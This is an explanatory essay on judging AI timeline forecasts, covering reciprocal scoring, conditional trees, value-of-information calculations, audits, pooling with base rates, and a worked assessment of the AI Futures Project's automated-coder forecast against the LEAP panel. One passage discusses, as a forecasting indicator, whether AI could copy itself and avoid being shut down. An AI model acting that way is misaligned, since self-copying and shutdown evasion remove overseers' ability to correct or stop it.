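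This is encouraging, but the experiment was an easy test. The participants were predicting the answers of a panel of superforecasters who were competing for prizes based on what actually happened, so matching the panel was almost the same task as predicting the outcome. For a question about 2100, the other group could not be scored on the outcome either. The ten questions also had published data that anyone could look up, which gave forecasters an obvious common starting point.

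A second study came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 different policies, and each forecaster earned more the closer they came to the other team's median. Although the teams could not communicate, their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. With no change in policy, their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of that September. The 2020 result was inside the range they thought plausible, and the ranking could be right even if the totals were wrong. But two teams that read the same research can agree closely and share its mistakes.

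The rules can even punish a forecaster who notices such a mistake. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, she cares partly about being right and partly about the prize for matching the others. If these have weights *a* and *b*, her best forecast is

(*a* × her own estimate + *b* × the median she expects) / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035, expects the other group to say 20%, and gives the prize for matching that group three times as much weight as the truth. She should then say 30%, which hides most of her disagreement from the organisers. The researchers assume that everybody receives independent and unbiased information, in which case she expects the others to agree with her and has nothing to hide. That assumption fails when forecasters share an error.

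They suggest using large teams so that useful evidence reaches both sides. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, that rises to 61%, and one person who finds the article still has to persuade enough colleagues to move the median. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they said the differences were small.

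Reciprocal scoring is therefore most useful for getting careful work from people the assessor already has reason to trust. It gives her no independent reason to trust them, and agreement between the groups shouldn't persuade her that both are right. FRI's misreported panel question has the same limitation because it rewards experts for predicting the panel's verdict.

### Finding an early indicator

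Some long-range forecasts have implications for events whose outcomes will be known soon. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes FRI's method for finding the most useful of these events. Interviewers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked each person to name an earlier event, at least 10% likely, that would greatly change this probability. Next they asked for a later event that would change it further, and they usually continued until the person had named three. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

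An indicator is valuable if it is likely enough to happen and would change the forecast when it did. To measure this, FRI uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a change in probability from *p* to *r* is

*r* ln(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*))

The indicator's value of information is the average of this quantity over its two possible results. Dividing that average by the value of learning the final outcome, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), gives the fraction of the uncertainty that the indicator should remove.

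As an illustration, suppose an assessor gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. She considers whether an AI system will complete a month-long software project unaided by the end of 2028, and thinks this 40% likely. If it happened, she would raise her 30% to 45%. To be coherent, she must then lower it to 20% if it doesn't happen, since 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.30. The divergence is 0.050 for the rise and 0.026 for the fall, so the value is

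0.4 × 0.050 + 0.6 × 0.026 ≈ 0.035

The value of learning the outcome would be 0.611, so the indicator should remove about 5.8% of her uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin's measure gives a similar figure of 7%, because her expected movement is 0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015 and her starting uncertainty is 0.21.

An event that would change a forecast more can be a less useful indicator if it is unlikely to happen. If a forecaster would move to 90% after an event that is only 2% likely, that indicator can be expected to remove just 2.7% of her uncertainty, because the event almost certainly won't happen and she would learn almost nothing from its absence.

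To test the method, FRI had eight skilled forecasters rate some of the new questions and ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. The best interview question, about whether AI systems would take drastic administrative action such as freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year, scored 3.55%. The best website question, regardless of date, scored 0.28%. This comparison is a little unfair to the websites because their users choose questions for many reasons besides what they imply about extinction. The ratings also relied on quick judgements about very small probabilities.

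A larger problem is that these values rest on what forecasters say they would do. Nobody yet knows whether someone who says an event would move them from 30% to 45% will change their forecast that much or find a reason why the event doesn't count. The assessor should get both conditional probabilities in writing, then compare them with what the forecaster says after the event. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) records such probabilities for four of FRI's most informative questions by asking people to forecast extinction assuming that each event does or doesn't happen.

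An indicator also does not show what would happen if someone caused the event. Karger and colleagues note that a forecaster may expect more COVID-19 deaths if the government mandates masks, even if he is sure that masks save lives, because governments are more likely to mandate them when deaths are high. Similarly, governments may be more likely to pause AI development when AGI looks close. The difference between a forecaster's probabilities with and without a pause is therefore not his estimate of the pause's effect.

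### Separating two rival forecasts

An indicator can be very informative to one forecaster and useless for settling his dispute with another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Dan gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035, Eve gives it 10%, and they consider the same month-long software project.

| | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI completes the project by the end of 2028 | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 if it does | 75% | 30% |
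| Chance of AGI by 2035 if it doesn't | 25% | 5% |

If AI completes the project, the likelihood ratio in Dan's favour is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. An observer who was initially 50% confident that Dan's probability for the project was the better one should now be 78% confident. If AI fails, her confidence should drop to 27%.

Dan and Eve themselves may still disagree. They started 50 percentage points apart, and would be 45 points apart after a success and 20 after a failure. FRI calls the expected reduction in disagreement the "value of discrimination". It measures disagreement by the divergence rather than in percentage points, and finds a compromise between the two probabilities for the indicator by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Here the compromise is 43%, so the expected gap is

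0.43 × 45 + 0.57 × 20 ≈ 31

points. Most of the disagreement would survive, because Eve thinks that even an AI capable of month-long projects would probably be more than seven years from AGI.

FRI looked for such indicators in a joint study with people who were worried about AI risk and people who were sceptical of it. One of the strongest for 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, theoretical arguments rarely moved the sceptics, but they would take notice of a real demonstration. The worried group would be less worried if several more years of progress passed without one. Either result should therefore bring the two groups' views closer.

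The study also found that the best indicators were fairly different for each group. Worried participants cared most about progress in making AI do what people intend, while sceptics watched for lethal technologies and actual harm. A list of events that would change one side's mind may therefore do little to change the other's. Given the results of FRI's 2022 tournament, an assessor also cannot simply side with the group that has the better near-term record. An event can help an assessor decide between rival long-range views only if both sides have said beforehand what it would imply for their views.

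Sometimes there may be no such event. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people often disagree because they see the world differently, and that asking them all about the same conditions can miss this. Dan might think in terms of time horizons, for example, and Eve in terms of how companies adopt new tools. The post suggests that each use the other's way of breaking up the question and fill in their own probabilities. If Eve uses Dan's steps and still gets 10%, the assessor can see which step they disagree about and look for an indicator there. If she gets 50%, they disagreed about how to break up the question, and Eve has to explain why her method gives such a different answer.

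## Combining the checks: a full assessment of one AI timeline forecast

After working through the checks, an assessor has a list of findings, which might include a loose definition, a doubtful growth rate and a forecaster who gains from predicting early dates. To act on the forecast, she needs a probability. Forecasting researchers have written checklists for this stage that are good at finding faults, but nobody can tell from the number of faults how wrong a predicted date is likely to be.

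### Checklists and audits

Joseph Martino, a US Air Force officer, set out four rounds of questions in his textbook *Technological Forecasting for Decision Making* (third edition, 1993). Before turning to the forecast, the user asks what she needs to know and then what could make the technology change. She then checks whether the forecast covers those causes and, last, whether its data and reasoning are reliable. This order saves work. For example, someone who wants to know when AI will write software can put aside a forecast of chip prices without checking its data or reasoning, because it leaves out improvements in algorithms.

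Martino left users to weigh the answers themselves. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, who was not involved in Stuart Armstrong's toolbox, proposed a method closer to a financial audit. He and other researchers turned the evidence on forecasting methods into principles, eventually 140 of them, and an auditor rates how well a forecast follows each. The principles include being conservative when uncertainty is high and keeping forecasts independent of politics.

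In *Global Warming: Forecasts by Scientists versus Scientific Forecasts* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong audited the climate forecasts in a chapter of that year's report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They found enough information to rate 89 of the principles and judged that the panel had violated 72 of them. They concluded that a forecast of warming was no more credible than a forecast of cooling.

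The next year they and Willie Soon audited US government forecasts of polar bear numbers. In 2009 Steven Amstrup, who had worked on those forecasts, and his colleagues replied that the auditors had misunderstood the Arctic, the bears and the mathematics. They also argued that the principles were too ambiguous and subjective for auditing science. Another weakness of the climate audit is that it covered a chapter evaluating climate models, while the main projections of warming are in a different chapter.

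Outcomes are better evidence than either side's ratings. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it, or 14 after the researchers accounted for errors in the modellers' assumptions about greenhouse gases and other influences. Forecasters can still find faults in climate models. Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes (2011) showed that simple statistical models did well against one leading climate model over horizons of about ten years. But they found this by comparing forecasts with data, and a count of violations can't replace that comparison.

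The count fails because it ignores the size and direction of each fault. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, one wrong growth rate moved the date by 14 years, while a hundredfold error about the brain moved it by five. A forecaster could break twenty documentation rules without moving the date. The assessor should therefore record which way each finding moves the forecast and roughly how far.

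### Two rules for adjusting a forecast

If a forecaster has a record of giving ranges, the assessor can use it to correct new ones. Suppose that past 80% intervals, which should have contained the truth 80% of the time, caught it only 40% of the time. In a normal distribution, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, and a 40% interval extends 0.52. The forecaster's ranges reached only as far as a true 40% interval, so the right standard deviation is

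1.28 / 0.52 ≈ 2.4

times the one the forecaster used. An 80% interval from 2030 to 2040 would become one from 2023 to 2047, which begins in the past. For a timeline, it is better to widen the logarithm of the wait. Starting from 2026, the same interval then becomes roughly 2028 to 2061. On either scale, the ends of the old interval, which the forecaster took for the 10% and 90% points, become the 30% and 70% points.

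The factor of 2.4 is reliable only if it is based on a long record. If it comes from four successes in ten intervals, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, and the right factor anywhere from about 1.1 to more than 8.

Widening also leaves the median where it was, so it is no cure for a forecaster whose dates are always too early. For that, the assessor can pool the forecast with a base-rate estimate:

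pooled probability = *w* × forecast + (1 − *w*) × base rate

Here *w* is the weight on the forecast, and she should publish it with the result. Both probabilities must be for the same event by the same date, and if the forecast is conditional, she has to convert it to an unconditional probability first. If she both widens the forecast and pools it to correct the same fault, she corrects that fault twice.

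### An automated coder by the end of 2027

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* of August gives newer dates and adds Halstead's forecast.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
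|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead both give January 2027 as their 10% date and differ mainly about how long the wait could be. If the logarithm of the wait follows a normal curve on each side of the median, the three forecasts imply that the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027 was about 54% for Kokotajlo, 34% for Halstead and 20% for Lifland, an average of 36%.

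In November the group changed its forecast again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably arrive in 2027. A company that no longer needed human researchers would hardly still need human engineers, so each forecaster should give an automated coder a more than 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive by then. Since that work includes coding, at least one of them must put the automated coder at 65% or more, and 65% is a fair reading of the group's view.

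### Claim and base rate

The definition is clear about what the AI must do, but it depends on a choice that companies may never face in public. A company can use AI for nearly all its coding and still keep its engineers for other reasons, so two honest judges could disagree by a year about when an automated coder arrived.

The condition attached to the dates matters more. Until August, readers couldn't tell whether the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. The AI Futures Project admits that its supplementary materials implied they did, while some authors were explicitly assuming no such slowdown. The dates are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so part of the change since April may come from the new condition. A slowdown is a real possibility. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that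 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for one, though President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

For a base rate, the assessor might look at earlier predictions of human-level AI. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, the deadlines for 15 such predictions had passed, and all 15 had failed. A common rule for short records adds one success and one failure, which gives 1/17, or 6%. She might instead use Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, of which 42% came true by the lenient count. Human-level AI is a harder goal than coding, and many of Kurzweil's predictions concerned easier ones, so the average of the two rates, 24%, is a rough starting point.

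### The assumption behind the November update

The largest influence on the November dates was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The arithmetic is simple. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is

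1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Both inputs are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the first input ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and is 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

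| Overall pace | Share caused by AI | Pace due to AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 80% | 1.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 50% (invented) | 1.5 times |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.3 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 2.6 times |

The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A result of 1.7 would therefore be surprising, but 1.3 would have been within the range he expected and would hardly justify bringing a forecast forward by years.

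The 80% is the weaker of the two inputs because it is METR's guess. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that computation used for experiments is a likely cause. If so, AI's share is smaller, and progress depends more on how fast companies can buy computing power.

Tadepalli also objects that faster AI research is no evidence that an AI researcher would soon lead to superintelligence, since data from other fields might be the bottleneck. This is a good objection to the group's later milestones, but it hardly affects the automated coder milestone, because coding is part of AI research.

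### The trend

In August the group's favourite method extrapolated "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus one must go from 1 to 19, so the wait is

5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months

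which gives May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 8 months (invented) | June 2029 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |

This is an improvement on time horizons, where nobody knew what length of task to aim for, because the choice of target barely affects this forecast. The forecast depends mostly on the present uplift, and the evidence on that conflicts. Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, while the top of the range in METR's study was 1.2. METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

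Using newer surveys would make the forecast date much earlier. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model in October reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Putting 12 into the formula moves the date for an automated coder to February 2027. But an assessor should leave these surveys out. Infobae reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

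### The model

The forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons agreed in August, but this is only modestly reassuring because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

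The model then failed its next test. In Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026 was below 4%. If METR's estimates are right, that happened within three months. On a normal curve, widening the distribution by a factor of 2.4 would have raised the 4% to about 24%, and the widening rule is meant to allow for surprises like this one.

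Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the model runs that matched METR's result, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date became later. Selecting runs this way is reasonable if the model is roughly right, but the runs they kept all come from the far end of its range, and they could not establish why the model had been wrong. Until they do, the February date deserves little weight.

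They also used simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these rely on Anthropic's figures for its staff or automation, so they share a data source as well as authors.

The authors treat their doubts about the model very differently. In August, Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes, and Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date earlier by a month. These differences may explain some of the gap between their forecasts, and an assessor who averages the three already includes some allowance for error.

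### The record

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes events month by month, so readers can check it as the months pass. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were later. The scenario therefore tests their understanding more than their dates.

In August the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. They thought the scenario had been right about coding automation in early 2026 and about American companies' lead over Chinese ones, which the scenario put at six months and a later analysis at about seven. Among the several misses they counted, China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026 as predicted, and security at the leading American companies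 was worse than predicted. Their biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, similarly found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. The scenario came out in early April, so events predicted to take five months took six, about 83% of the predicted pace.

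These percentages depend on which predictions the group counts. According to an article on the blog Second Thoughts, the group's earlier grade of 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's effect on the speed of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it. For the August grade, the authors dropped some older predictions, another choice an outsider might have made differently.

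AI's effect on research, the measure closest to an automated coder, has also been the least stable. It was far behind the scenario in both gradings, but in November Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead. Progress may have sped up that much, or they may be unable to measure the effect well. If they can't measure it well, neither the old deficit nor the new lead is strong evidence about the date.

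Their revisions have gone in both directions. In January, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than the scenario and gave a date of around 2030. All three updates since then have moved the dates earlier. In three months, Lifland's implied chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027 has risen from about 20% to more than 50%. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% has up to a 40% chance of later reaching 50%, so the rise doesn't prove that Lifland overreacted.

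### Incentives

The AI Futures Project called for a pause in the same November update that gave its new dates, and an early date makes the case for a pause more urgent. But people will check a forecast for 2027 within about a year, and the group's influence rests on its reputation for accuracy. These pressures probably make the group readier to publish an alarming result quickly. It said that it had hurried and that the modelling might contain errors.

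The incentives behind the evidence matter at least as much. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. Anthropic also decided which evidence METR could publish. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would help other companies go faster. His argument is plausible, but it doesn't make the result any easier for outsiders to check.

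METR took no payment from Anthropic, although the company gave it free use of its models for the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. In METR's favour, Zvi says its team had not expected much acceleration.

### Outside evidence on the pace

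Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers support that doesn't depend on Anthropic's private data. Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. But Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a one-time change in method like this may not happen again. The finding supports a faster trend, but not the claim that AI is now speeding up its own development.

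Naam, however, presents evidence that AI does much worse on the real work of OpenAI and Google than on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests a possible reason for this gap. It forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. The tasks AI could complete 90% of the time would take people only hours or days. An automated coder has to do all of a company's software work, including the parts that are hard to check, so the gap is a reason to expect a later date.

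Forecasters who looked at the same problem have also disagreed with the group. FutureSearch (2025) expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other AI 2027 forecasters expected. Zvi takes the prospect of very fast progress seriously, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. An automated coder is an easier milestone, so his view is closer to the group's than it first looks.

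### The pooled probability

The group's 65% assumes no deliberate slowdown. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown large enough to matter, and that an automated coder would then have a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The overall forecast is

0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.57

or 57%. The table pools this with the average base rate of 24% and with each of the two rates behind it.

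| Weight on the forecast | Base rate 6% | Base rate 24% | Base rate 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 24% | 42% |
| ¼ | 19% | 32% | 46% |
| ½ | 32% | 41% | 50% |
| ¾ | 44% | 49% | 53% |
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |

A weight of about one half seems right for this forecast. The forecasters state probabilities, publish their methods and correct their mistakes, and *AI 2027* has matched events better than most detailed scenarios could be expected to, so their forecast deserves far more weight than a typical AI prediction. But their latest revision depends on evidence that almost nobody can examine, and on a model that had just failed for unknown reasons. With a weight of one half and a base rate of 24%, the chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027 is about 41%.

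The choice of forecast matters as much as the weight given to it. If the assessor sets aside the November update, uses the August average of 36% and reduces it proportionally for a slowdown, the forecast falls to about 32% and the pooled figure to 28%. At either figure, a company would probably make contingency plans for an automated coder next year, but it would not have enough evidence to decide whether to stop hiring engineers.

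### The same checks on a slow forecast

The same checks apply to the LEAP experts' median date of 2050 for AGI. The forecast is precise, and without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, it gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. It does worse on assumptions, trend and model, because a median of many people's answers has no argument to examine. An assessor can't check it for a doubtful growth rate or see what would change it. It is also older, since the survey closed six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

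The LEAP panel's members have fewer obvious reasons to favour a particular date than a campaigning group or a company has. The track records of two closely related groups are more worrying. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament gave low probabilities to AI results that then happened, and the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have moved their dates earlier in each survey since 2022.

The two adjustment rules give different results. For a base rate, the assessor could use the 71 years since the Dartmouth proposal, in which nobody built AGI. The rule used above for short records then puts the chance of success in the next 13 years at 13/85, or 15%, and averaging that with the panel's 20% gives 18%. If she instead thinks the panel is as overconfident as the forecaster whose 80% intervals contained the outcome 40% of the time, the 25% point of the panel's range becomes roughly a 39% point.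 After allowing for the condition, the chance of AGI by 2039 rises to about 31%. The higher figure is more defensible because the record of underestimating AI is a better reason to adjust this forecast than a count of years without success, although the factor of 2.4 used to widen the range comes from an invented forecaster.

The fast and slow forecasts conflict most directly over AI that can do all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows progress down. A curve fitted to the panel's dates gives AGI well under a 1% chance by then, even though the panel's definition is easier to meet. To compare the two forecasts, we can use 50% for the group and nearly zero for the panel, and assume no slowdown. If no such AI exists at the end of 2027, an observer who had trusted both equally should be about 67% confident in the panel. If it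 does exist, she should abandon the panel's forecast.
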